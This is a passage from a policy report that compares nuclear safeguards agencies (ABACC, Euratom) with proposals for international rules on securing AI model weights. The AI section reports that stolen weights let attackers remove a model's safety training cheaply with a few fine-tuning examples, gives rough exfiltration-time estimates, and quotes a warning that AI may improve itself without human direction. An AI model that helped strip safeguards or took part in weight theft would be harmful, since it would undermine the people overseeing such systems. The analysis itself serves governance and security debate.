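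The change should make Brazil's accounts more credible, because the office that checks the plants no longer belongs to an organisation that operates some of them. ANSN now attends meetings of the committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement, and it owns the safeguards laboratory where ABACC held part of its 2025 course on enrichment plants. But ANSN is a young agency, and it has to supervise a well-funded navy that has done nuclear work since the 1970s. In August 2026 the two set up a working group on licensing the submarine's maintenance centre and the systems that handle its fuel, according to O Tempo's *ANSN e Marinha criam grupo de trabalho para licenciamento de submarino nuclear* (2026). How ANSN behaves when it wants something the navy would prefer not to give will be better evidence of its independence than its founding law.

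### If one country acts alone

Argentina and Brazil are most likely to split over the Additional Protocol. Argentina has fewer military secrets to protect than Brazil and more to gain from pleasing its customers. Milei, like Menem in the 1990s, has aligned the country closely with the United States. Under Menem, Argentina joined the NPT three and a half years before Brazil, and ABACC carried on as before because both countries were already bound by nearly all the treaty's obligations.

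A protocol for Argentina alone would do more damage. IAEA inspectors could visit workshops in Argentina but would have no routine right to enter similar ones in Brazil, and ABACC would be running a common system for two countries with different obligations. The suppliers' exemption would then serve only Brazil, which would find it harder to present its refusal as a regional position. Brazil might give in, as it eventually did over the NPT, or it might decide that Argentina had sided against it and become less open with Argentine inspectors.

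Brazil could also cause a split over submarine fuel. Under Article 13, the arrangement for this fuel is between Brazil and the IAEA, although the request goes through ABACC. If the terms gave ABACC only the total amount of uranium, Argentina would know less about some of Brazil's material than it does now. Brazil has included ABACC in the consultations, which makes this less likely.

Neither country has much reason to leave ABACC. A country that left would still have to accept IAEA safeguards under the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, so it would lose access to its neighbour's plants and gain very little freedom.

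Bad relations between the two countries' presidents have not disrupted the inspections so far. Javier Milei of Argentina and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil have been on poor terms since Milei's election campaign in 2023. ABACC carried out its full inspection plan in 2024 and made more inspections in 2025. The committee that oversees the Quadripartite Agreement met for the twenty-fourth time on 3 November 2026, in Rio de Janeiro.

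## Attempts at regional inspection elsewhere, 1957–2026

No other pair of countries has set up an agency like ABACC. The only other regional inspectorate, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), is thirty-four years older and works on a different principle. Six months after Argentina and Brazil signed the Bilateral Agreement, North and South Korea promised mutual inspections, but neither ever inspected the other.

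### Euratom's inspectors

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded Euratom in March 1957 to build up a nuclear industry at a time of energy shortage. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a lawyer at the European Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that they gave it inspectors mainly to satisfy the United States, then the largest supplier of nuclear material. The United States would export only material that stayed in civilian use and could be traced. Common inspection was also meant to keep West Germany from building a bomb. Because the same rules applied to French civil plants, West Germany probably found them easier to accept.

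Euratom's safeguards have a narrower aim than ABACC's. Under Article 77 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the European Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its holder's declared use. That use may be military, and Article 84 exempts material while it is being processed for defence or kept at a military site. France could therefore belong to Euratom while preparing its first nuclear test, which it carried out in 1960.

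Within the civil industry, Euratom has much more power than ABACC, which can only report a problem to the two governments. Euratom's inspectors have access "at all times" to every place, record and person connected with the material, as far as their task requires. If someone obstructs an inspection, the Commission applies for an order enforcing it to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. It can also punish a company directly by putting it under outside management for up to four months or taking away its nuclear material.

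Under Article 86 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium that it safeguards, but companies and states that acquire the material properly have an unlimited right to use it and bear any gain or loss in its value. Carlson (2021), in *Nuclear Verification in a Middle East WMD Free Zone*, argues that common ownership still strengthens Euratom's claim to full information, because no country can treat the material as purely its own.

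Carlson also points out that Euratom lets inspectors work in their own countries because it believes they do better in a familiar language and culture. It relies on permanent careers in a European service to protect them from national pressure, whereas ABACC relies on each country's interest in catching violations by the other. Euratom's method requires governments to hand control of safeguards to a common institution. Most EU members no longer have a national safeguards authority, but Argentina and Brazil kept theirs.

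### Sharing the work with the IAEA

When Euratom's members without nuclear weapons joined the NPT, the IAEA had to inspect plants that Euratom was already inspecting. At first, IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom inspectors work or joined them in teams. The IAEA later acknowledged that this caused unnecessary duplication. At two plants making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, it needed 650 and 400 person-days of inspection.

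In April 1992 the two agencies adopted the New Partnership Approach, under which one inspector would do each job for both agencies, with quality checks so that each agency could still reach its own conclusions. Their original agreement had already required them to avoid unnecessary duplication, much as the Quadripartite Agreement requires of ABACC and the IAEA. Such a clause evidently achieves little until the agencies decide how to divide the inspection work.

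The Additional Protocol took effect in 2004 in the fifteen countries then in the EU. Some of ABACC's defenders say the protocol reduced Euratom's role by strengthening the IAEA and national governments. They have a point, because Euratom's powers are tied to nuclear material and the protocol covers more than that. Still, Euratom carries out about 1,200 inspections a year, according to Carlson, more than half of them jointly with the IAEA. It inspects all of France's civil plants, while the IAEA visits only a few. Its reporting rules are also still developing, and a new safeguards regulation took effect in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

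### What the two Koreas agreed

North and South Korea had fought a war from 1950 to 1953 and had never signed a peace treaty. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had not yet let the IAEA inspect its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon. The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea until late 1991.

That December the South Korean prime minister, Chung Won Shik, proposed that both countries accept full IAEA inspection and inspect each other. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Koreas Move Toward Accord to Bar A-Arms* reported that North Korea had said it would agree to mutual inspection once the American weapons were gone. The two governments signed a Joint Declaration on 20 January 1992, and it took effect a month later.

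The declaration went further than anything Argentina and Brazil had accepted. Both Koreas renounced nuclear weapons and also promised to have no plants for enrichment or reprocessing, two technologies that Argentina and Brazil had insisted on keeping. But its inspection clause was weak. In the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (1992), each country would inspect subjects "chosen by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". Either country could therefore refuse any site the other chose. Argentina and Brazil had consented in advance, by treaty, to the inspection of all their nuclear material, and they let ABACC choose the plants and dates.

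A Joint Nuclear Control Commission was to work out the procedures. When it first met, on 19 March 1992, the two Koreas had given themselves about two months to agree on rules, and inspections were to begin within 20 days after that. The Christian Science Monitor's *Two Koreas Launch Joint Nuclear Committee* noted that the accord did not appear to hold North Korea to a strict schedule and did not mention Yongbyon.

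### How the Korean talks failed

The commission met 13 times in ten months. According to the chronology in NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*, South Korea first suggested 4 regular and 12 special inspections a year. Two weeks later it asked for at least 16 regular inspections of nuclear sites and 40 special inspections of military bases. ABACC made 11 inspections in its first year, after a decade of visits and talks between Argentine and Brazilian engineers.

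The two Koreas also disagreed about what an equal exchange would be. South Korea wanted each side to open the same number of sites. North Korea offered to open only Yongbyon and demanded access to every American base in the South, to check that the nuclear weapons were gone. Both demands had some basis, because North Korea had only one major nuclear complex but feared weapons that could be at any base, while South Korea feared that the North was hiding nuclear work at military sites. In June South Korea said the North could inspect American bases if it opened its own military bases in return, but the North refused.

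South Korea had also proposed special inspections at 24 hours' notice, which North Korea rejected in July. By then the South was accusing the North of breaking the declaration by building a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which the North called a "radiochemical laboratory". North Korea argued that the IAEA's inspections, which had begun that spring, had removed all suspicion, but South Korea said they were not enough.

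By autumn the talks had become tied to Team Spirit, a large annual exercise by American and South Korean forces. South Korea decided to resume the exercise because the talks were not making progress, then offered to cancel it if the North adopted inspection rules by the end of November and allowed a first inspection by 20 December. At the thirteenth meeting, on 25 January 1993, North Korea refused to negotiate until the exercise was cancelled, and the commission did not meet again.

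While North and South Korea were still arguing about how to begin inspections, the IAEA found that North Korea's samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

The river dispute had also held up nuclear cooperation in South America, but a treaty on water levels could settle it. The Korean conflict was about which government should survive, and South Korea's security depended on troops from the United States, which was not a party to the talks. Doyle recommends keeping nuclear dialogue as separate as possible from other disputes, but this would have been extremely difficult in Korea because the bases and exercises were part of what each side feared.

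### Proposals for the Middle East

Egypt and Iran first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East in 1974. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, is the only country in the proposed zone outside the NPT. The six Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council announced a joint nuclear energy programme in 2006. Kutchesfahani (2014), in *Prospects for a Middle East Regional Safeguards Organization*, proposed giving that programme an inspectorate modelled on ABACC, as an easier first step than a regional ban on nuclear weapons.

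In the second phase, the Gulf states would bring in countries that needed energy, including Egypt, Jordan, Syria and Turkey. They might build shared power stations on their borders, and countries that wanted help would first have to accept the Additional Protocol. Iran and Israel would join last. Kutchesfahani also advised postponing discussion of violations until the members trusted each other more, because Argentina and Brazil had not discussed them while building confidence.

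She raises most of the objections herself. Argentina and Brazil were competitors with no real cause for war, whereas some Middle Eastern governments do not recognise others or have threatened to destroy them. In 2014 none of the Gulf states had even a research reactor, so inspectors would have had almost nothing to inspect. The United Arab Emirates has since built four power reactors, but it has renounced enrichment and already has an Additional Protocol. The plan would therefore begin where inspection is easiest and least needed, and reach the countries that worry their neighbours last. ABACC instead gave priority to material from the two secret programmes.

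Carlson's plan is more demanding. He assumes a zone of 24 states: the Arab League's 22 members, Iran and Israel. All would accept comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol, and a regional inspectorate would work beside the IAEA. He takes mutual inspection from ABACC, and the right of access to every relevant place and person from Euratom. Inspectors would go, as far as possible, to the countries that most concern their own governments.

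This is harder with more countries. Argentina and Brazil form one pair, while 24 states form 276, many without diplomatic relations. A rota that always sent Israelis to Iran and Iranians to Israel would cover the most important relationship but leave the other members with little to do. Carlson therefore accepts that the inspectorate would have to balance pairing states that suspect each other against representing all members fairly. It would also be expensive and need years to train its staff. ABACC had a head start on training because, as Doyle reports, many Argentine and Brazilian specialists had already taken US-sponsored safeguards courses.

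Carlson suggests borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention to handle suspicions that routine inspection cannot settle. Any member of the convention can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under the Korean declaration, the country facing inspection could block it by itself.

Israel's weapons are the hardest part. Carlson thinks Israel is unlikely to disarm before joining, so he outlines a gradual route. Israel would first separate its civil and military programmes, stop making bomb material and accept inspection of its whole civil programme. It would tell the IAEA how much material remained in military use, but inspectors would not look for that material or check it. Israel would then dismantle its weapons in stages and place the material under safeguards until all of it was covered. Its neighbours would have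 to accept full inspection while Israel still had bombs, which is very close to the inequality that Argentina and Brazil objected to in the NPT. Egypt already refuses to accept the Additional Protocol until Israel joins the NPT.

In the Belfer Center's *The Middle Eastern Weapons of Mass Destruction Free Zone (WMDFZ)* (2013), Olli Heinonen and Christian Charlier warn that a body like ABACC or Euratom may not be sufficient, because neither has a legal mandate to confirm that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. Kutchesfahani writes that ABACC's inspections cover what the Additional Protocol requires, but this is wrong, and the mistake is serious in a region where Iraq, Libya and Syria all hid nuclear work from inspectors. Carlson largely meets Heinonen and Charlier's objection by making the protocol compulsory. The regional inspectors would then build confidence and do some of the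 routine work, while the IAEA would still do most of the searching for secret plants.

### India and Pakistan, and Northeast Asia

Pakistan proposed in 1979 that it and India inspect each other's nuclear facilities. India declined. It was worried about China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964 and would not have been covered by the inspections, and it regarded regional limits as a poor substitute for global disarmament. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

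India and Pakistan have swapped lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under a 1988 agreement not to attack those sites. Argentina and Brazil also exchanged lists, but they went on to inspect each other's sites, which India and Pakistan have never done. The Los Alamos workshop that Doyle summarises took place five months after the 1998 tests. Its report urges strong American support for "bus diplomacy" between India and Pakistan, by analogy with the river settlement in South America. This was sensible advice about where to start, though it was not a plan for inspection.

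In the 1990s, Japanese and American specialists suggested Asian versions of Euratom, with names such as ASIATOM and PACATOM, for cooperation on fuel, waste and safety as well as safeguards. More recently, a centre for nuclear abolition at Nagasaki University asked for a study of ABACC. In Northeast Asia, Japan and South Korea would be the most plausible pair for mutual inspection, since neither has nuclear weapons and both have large civil nuclear industries. But both already have comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol, so inspecting each other would reveal little that the IAEA does not already check. It would also not address the arsenals of China and North Korea, which worry them most.

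### Testing the conditions for success

Most participants in the Los Alamos workshop doubted that lessons from Argentina and Brazil would transfer to other countries. They thought Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger motives to seek the bomb. In explaining why the South American case worked, Kutchesfahani emphasises sustained dialogue, trust and political leadership. Aguilar, in *Brasil – Argentina e o Sistema Regional de Salvaguardas Nucleares* (2013), adds the end of the Cold War, outside pressure, democracy and a shortage of money in both countries.

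Trust and political will are nearly impossible to test, because the main evidence for them is that the governments reached an agreement. Six other conditions are more concrete and easier to compare.

| Condition | Argentina and Brazil, 1990 | Euratom's founders, 1957 | The two Koreas, 1992 | India and Pakistan | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable nuclear programmes | Yes | No | No | Roughly | No |
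| No live territorial conflict | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No existing arsenal | Yes | Yes | Probably | No, since 1998 | No |
| Strong trade ties | Growing | Yes | No | No | Few |
| Civilian control | Yes | Yes | South only | India only | Mixed |
| Shared resentment of outside rules | Yes | Little | North only | Yes | Partly |

These cases can rule out some explanations but are too few to prove any. Only two regional inspectorates exist, North and South Korea are the only other states that seriously negotiated one, and the remaining schemes never got past the proposal stage.

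The absence of a live territorial conflict is the best-supported condition for mutual inspection. Argentina and Brazil signed their first nuclear accord seven months after settling the river dispute. France and West Germany had also disputed the Saar, a coal-mining region that France controlled after the war. It returned to Germany in January 1957, less than three months before the six governments signed the Euratom treaty. Wherever such a conflict continued, mutual inspection failed or never started. India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, and Israel and Iran the following month. A settlement may partly show that two governments already want to cooperate, but the Korean talks suggest that an unsettled conflict also hinders inspection directly, because every request to see a military site looks like spying.

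Comparable nuclear programmes matter when countries trade access with each other. The Korean negotiators could not agree how many American bases should be opened in exchange for access to Yongbyon. Euratom avoided this problem because its inspectors belong to a common institution, so Luxembourg did not need a nuclear industry comparable to France's. ABACC has also survived a growing imbalance between its two members, which suggests that similarity matters more for starting mutual inspection than for sustaining it.

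Whether an existing arsenal is an obstacle depends on the purpose of the inspections. Euratom can check civil material in a country that has nuclear weapons because it exempts defence material. An agency like ABACC, which is meant to show that neither side has a weapon, cannot do so until any weapons are gone. India and Pakistan could in principle inspect each other's civil reactors, but neither would learn much about the weapons it fears. The Koreas probably had no nuclear weapons of their own in 1992, yet their attempt at inspection still failed.

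Trade seems to have been more a result of good relations than a cause. According to Doyle, annual trade between Argentina and Brazil grew from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion by 1998, so most of the growth came after the two countries had opened their plants to each other. South Korea told the North that there could be no economic exchange without a nuclear accord, but this made no difference.

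The importance of civilian control is harder to judge. Civilian control helped to rein in Brazil's secret programmes, but generals signed the 1980 accord, and Pakistan was under military rule when it proposed mutual inspection to an elected Indian government. Any government, civilian or military, needs enough authority to open its own sites. North Korea's leaders almost certainly had that authority but chose not to use it.

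Among regional inspection efforts, shared resentment of outside rules was mostly a feature of South America's. India and Pakistan both rejected the NPT as discriminatory but did not inspect each other, while Euratom's founders accepted American conditions in order to buy American fuel. Resentment helps explain why Argentina and Brazil wanted their own agency before they would join the NPT, but it did not make either country willing to be inspected.

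In both successful cases, foreign suppliers offered something in return, a condition the list leaves out. Euratom's members got American nuclear material, and Argentina and Brazil had a chance to repair their standing with exporters. North Korea also had an offer, but it struck that deal with the United States rather than with South Korea. In October 1994 Washington promised it two modern reactors if it froze its plutonium programme, and the North agreed. The deal also committed North Korea to take steps to carry out the 1992 declaration, but set no date, and South Korean inspectors never entered Yongbyon.

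## Security duties in proposed AI agreements and the objection of inequality, 2023–2026

ABACC and Euratom track material that someone has to mine, process and carry. The most valuable part of an advanced AI system is a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the system. Researchers and a few governments have begun to propose international rules for such systems, and these proposals have revived Brazil's 1968 complaint about a treaty with two classes of member.

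### What a thief would take

The AI models behind chatbots consist of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. During training, a program runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the results. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, but copying their weights takes very little computing power.

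Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes:

1,000 × 8 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A thief who copies model weights leaves the owner with the original. Nuclear inspectors can discover a theft by checking the inventory and finding material missing, but the same check would not reveal that model weights had been copied.

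A stolen copy also defeats limits on who may build a powerful model. The most detailed draft of an AI treaty so far comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft would ban any training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations. It would leave groups of up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, unmonitored. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in training. Reaching the limit would take them:

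10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

That is slow enough to discourage most people from trying. But the same 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the stolen file in the example and leave 280 gigabytes for running it. The thief could therefore run a model that nobody could have trained on those machines in a reasonable time, though not for a whole country's users.

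Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who steals a model's weights can undo that training. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verifying AI agreements states that no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing a model's rules of behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards.

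### What guarding the weights involves

Some of the work resembles security at a nuclear site. The data centre needs guarded entrances, locked equipment, and checks on the drives and computers that people carry in and out. Employers have to vet staff with access to the weights, because a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to bribe or threaten an engineer than to break in.

Access control determines which people and programs can read the file containing a model's weights. Most engineers can do their jobs by sending the model questions and reading its answers, so few need access to the weights. A company can also require two people to approve any copy of the file.

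The size of the file also helps the defender. Answers are tiny compared with the weights, so a data centre can cap the rate at which data leaves and still send them. At one megabyte a second, the 1,000-gigabyte file would take more than eleven days to get out, giving people who monitor the traffic a good chance of noticing. The cap would not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the data centre needs both guards and network limits.

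Encryption protects stored model weights well, but the computer has to decrypt them to use them. Some processors have a protected area that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reviews tests of this method and concludes that it works today for small models. Most such protection runs on ordinary processors, and AI chips were on average 12 times faster in the tests. Another study Gomes cites found that data passed unencrypted between the ordinary processor and the AI chip.

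These security duties are easier to carry out at fewer sites. According to MIRI's summary, many agreements would require someone to monitor every running copy of a model, which may be feasible if the weights are secure in a small number of data centres. Those data centres would probably be in the United States and China, and other countries would have to use the models remotely. Good security would therefore increase the dependence that many governments already dislike.

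### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, not mainly to prevent theft. All members would accept the same limits on training. For training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only approved methods. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the training in writing.

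The rules on chips are just as strict. Within 120 days, each country would move every group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into data centres declared to a new technical body, and it would update its declaration every 90 days. The body would monitor how the owners used the chips, at first with inspectors on site. Every transfer of AI chips would need the body's approval and 14 days' notice. Countries outside the agreement could expect to be refused if they tried to buy AI chips or the machines that make them.

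The draft has much less on guarding model weights. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and the technical body would have to maintain "robust security practices". But the articles on training and chips set no standard for how a country must protect its own models. If the technical body asked, a country would have to give it copies of a model it was training under supervision, including the finished version, and a body that collected models from many countries would be an attractive target.

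This omission is easier to understand because Scher and colleagues, writing in August 2025, thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating a superintelligence. They accepted that the many models with published weights could not be recalled, and tried to stop the next generation instead. They also warned that if someone trained a model that was dangerous to run, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Theft would then matter much more, and a treaty that required countries to count chips but left the weights to each country's discretion would have a serious gap.

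The draft is unequal in a different way from the NPT, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to the rest. It would ban the same AI training for everyone, including the United States and China, but those two countries would control the agreement. They would be the first members of its executive council, which would appoint the head of the technical body, and each could veto that body's decisions. The council could invite other governments to its discussions without giving them a vote. American and Chinese officials could also interview AI researchers in other countries, though the researchers' own governments could sit in.

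Scher and colleagues openly defend this as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement would work without them, and that a small council can act quickly. They leave room for more members and say that the countries concerned would have to negotiate who joins.

The draft also has a rule similar to the NPT's cut-off date. Companies could keep running and slightly modifying models they had trained before the agreement, even those above the new limit. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models. Developers have published many of them, so other countries could use those too. But the American and Chinese companies with unpublished models would keep a lead that the treaty prevented anyone else from closing. Military and intelligence data centres could also get lighter inspection. Scher and colleagues admit that this might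 damage the agreement if others saw it as unfair.

### "The Open-Weight Paradox"

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, objects to restricting access. Gomes argues that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and change, are one of the few ways for poorer countries to have AI under their own control, because someone else has already paid for the training.

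One study cited in the article found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of the cloud regions offering such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Another estimate puts about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. Running a model has become far cheaper, but Gomes points out that this does not give a country the ability to train one. A government that rents a foreign model still sends its data abroad.

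According to Gomes, restrictions without a supervised alternative also move the danger elsewhere, because users turn to smuggled chips, unofficial tools and unaudited suppliers. For example, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite American export controls.

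Gomes wants the market to be regulated. The article proposes an international body with a role like the IAEA's, and chips that can prove how their owners use them. Large training runs would leave a signed record, and chips that failed to report at intervals would lose some of their capabilities. Regional authorities would check the records, so that richer countries do not do all the checking. These authorities would come under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc to which Argentina and Brazil belong.

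The proposal has two weaknesses. The first is that chips with all the features do not exist yet. The second is that one American company designs most AI chips and one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, so countries that distrust a treaty run by Washington and Beijing might not trust rules built into hardware they cannot make. Gomes answers that a group of states could jointly set the rules in each chip. This would help only if those states could check that the manufacturer had added nothing else.

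The more serious weakness is that small open-weight models run on ordinary computers, without any special chip. Gomes acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from these models cheaply. The article argues that the same method works on closed models when a company lets customers adjust them. In one experiment, ten examples costing less than 20 cents were enough. But a company can close a customer's account or withdraw the service, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

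On the most powerful models, Gomes is closer to the advocates of restriction than the article's title suggests. One of the article's three basic rules would tie models at roughly the current frontier to approved machines, so that nobody could copy them without permission. A developer that had published a model's weights could not comply, so the argument for openness applies mainly to models below that level.

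### Governments' objections

Gomes writes as an individual, but governments have made similar complaints. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governing AI also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South. That July, Brazil hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, India and China. The leaders called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with help for developing countries. Brazil's president, Lula, told them that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Later that month, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

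These leaders asked for access and a say in the rules, and none of them rejected a duty to protect weights. Their interests also differ. China might find a two-tier agreement acceptable, since MIRI's draft would make it one of the two countries in charge. Brazil and India would not have a vote on the first council. The United States objects for a different reason, which is that it opposes international control in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

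### Duties that follow capability

A rule on guarding weights could avoid the NPT's division of states if it depended on which models a developer had rather than where the developer was. A duty to protect the most capable models would fall first on the companies that own them, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Brazil would have no such duty until somebody trained or stored such a model there. There would then be a good reason for the duty, because a thief can do as much harm with a model stolen in São Paulo as with one stolen in California.

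The European Union's AI Act already works roughly like this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for its developer. Article 55 requires the developer to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The same rule covers European and foreign developers that put such models on the European market.

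This answers much of the complaint about status, but someone still has to decide which models are dangerous. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days the change would need approval from both the United States and China. Computing power is also an imperfect measure. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable models. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which could eventually cover countries that had no duties when they joined.

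The cost of compliance could make the same security rule harder on small organizations than on large ones. A large company can spread the cost of guards, vetting and secure computers over many customers, while a university or small national laboratory may have to pay for nearly the same protection with hardly any revenue. The leading companies might then come to favor strict security rules because such rules keep competitors out.

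The hardest disagreement is over publishing model weights. A duty to prevent theft does not by itself stop a developer from giving weights away. But it would be strange to require armed guards for a file that its owner could post online the next day, so a serious rule for dangerous models would probably limit publication too. That would close the route Gomes wants to keep open for countries that cannot train their own models. Tying duties to danger is a sound principle, but states are unlikely to accept it unless they have a say in where the threshold is set and some dependable access to the models above it.

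### The American rule on remote access

In late 2026 the United States was setting conditions for other countries without waiting for a treaty. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced a rule to close this route.

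The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, and an H100 counts for 15,824:

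12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

MIRI's draft would start monitoring at about a fiftieth of that size. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American company could therefore bring chips into Brazil without a licence, while a Brazilian company or Brazil's government would need one. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that the rule is not an embargo, but that Washington will decide each case by its own security criteria. The rule could affect the Brazilian federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer, as well as private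 data centres that Brazil has encouraged.

Brazil has been in a similar position before, when American decisions put the fuel for its first nuclear power station in doubt. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the new rule never explains why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém for TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. If so, Brazil could not get off the list just by guarding its computers better, because the United States would be objecting to the customer.

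The same rule removed the export-control category for model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 as part of a wider system of limits on AI exports, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing that May. American export policy has become stricter about where chips go and who uses them, while dropping its one specific control on weights. Such a rule can slow a rival's training, but it does not require anyone to protect a finished model.

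### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI must serve the public and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

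The last point could include protecting weights, though the announcement does not mention them. It also does not explain who would choose the experts, whether they could enter a data centre or what would happen if a developer refused. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

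Choosing the G20 partly answers the objection of inequality. Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are all members, so they could argue over the text before it was final. Brazil and India complained in the 1960s partly about a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had written between them. But most countries are not in the G20, and standards drafted by a British institute might still look like rules from one of the leading countries in AI. The compact would also need American and Chinese support to reach the most important developers.

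Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. If that is right, MIRI's 2025 assumption that existing models could be left running fairly safely will not hold much longer. The compact's independent checks would then have to cover both how the models behave and how well companies protect them.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil opposed the NPT together, but they now approach AI quite differently. Brazil has used BRICS to argue for rules centred on the United Nations and for wider access to the technology. Soon after taking office, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, turned down an invitation for the country to join BRICS, and he has courted American technology companies. In October 2025 OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans for a large data centre in Patagonia.

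The new American rule has also treated Argentina and Brazil differently. Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list for diversion risk, according to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (Lucas, 2026). Argentina may be absent less because of Milei's friendship with Washington than because it lacks a large Chinese customer. Either way, Argentine buyers have less reason than Brazilian ones to complain about the rule.

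Argentina and Brazil differ more over alignment with the United States than over the security of model weights, on which neither government has taken a prominent position. Both countries depend on foreign chips and neither has a leading AI developer, so both would probably want a say in rules that decided which models they could host. But to create a regional authority under Mercosur, as Gomes proposes, the two governments would have to agree on its purpose. At present, one sees American leadership in AI mainly as an opportunity, while the other also sees it as a source of dependence.

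## How neighbours or rivals could inspect each other's AI security

Nobody appears to have proposed an agency like ABACC for AI. The idea is an inference from the nuclear case, and no government has tried it.

Writers on AI agreements usually start from models other than ABACC. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and from export controls. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would eventually inspect data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals but leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Gomes's suggested regional authorities come closest to ABACC, although they would mainly check records produced by the chips.

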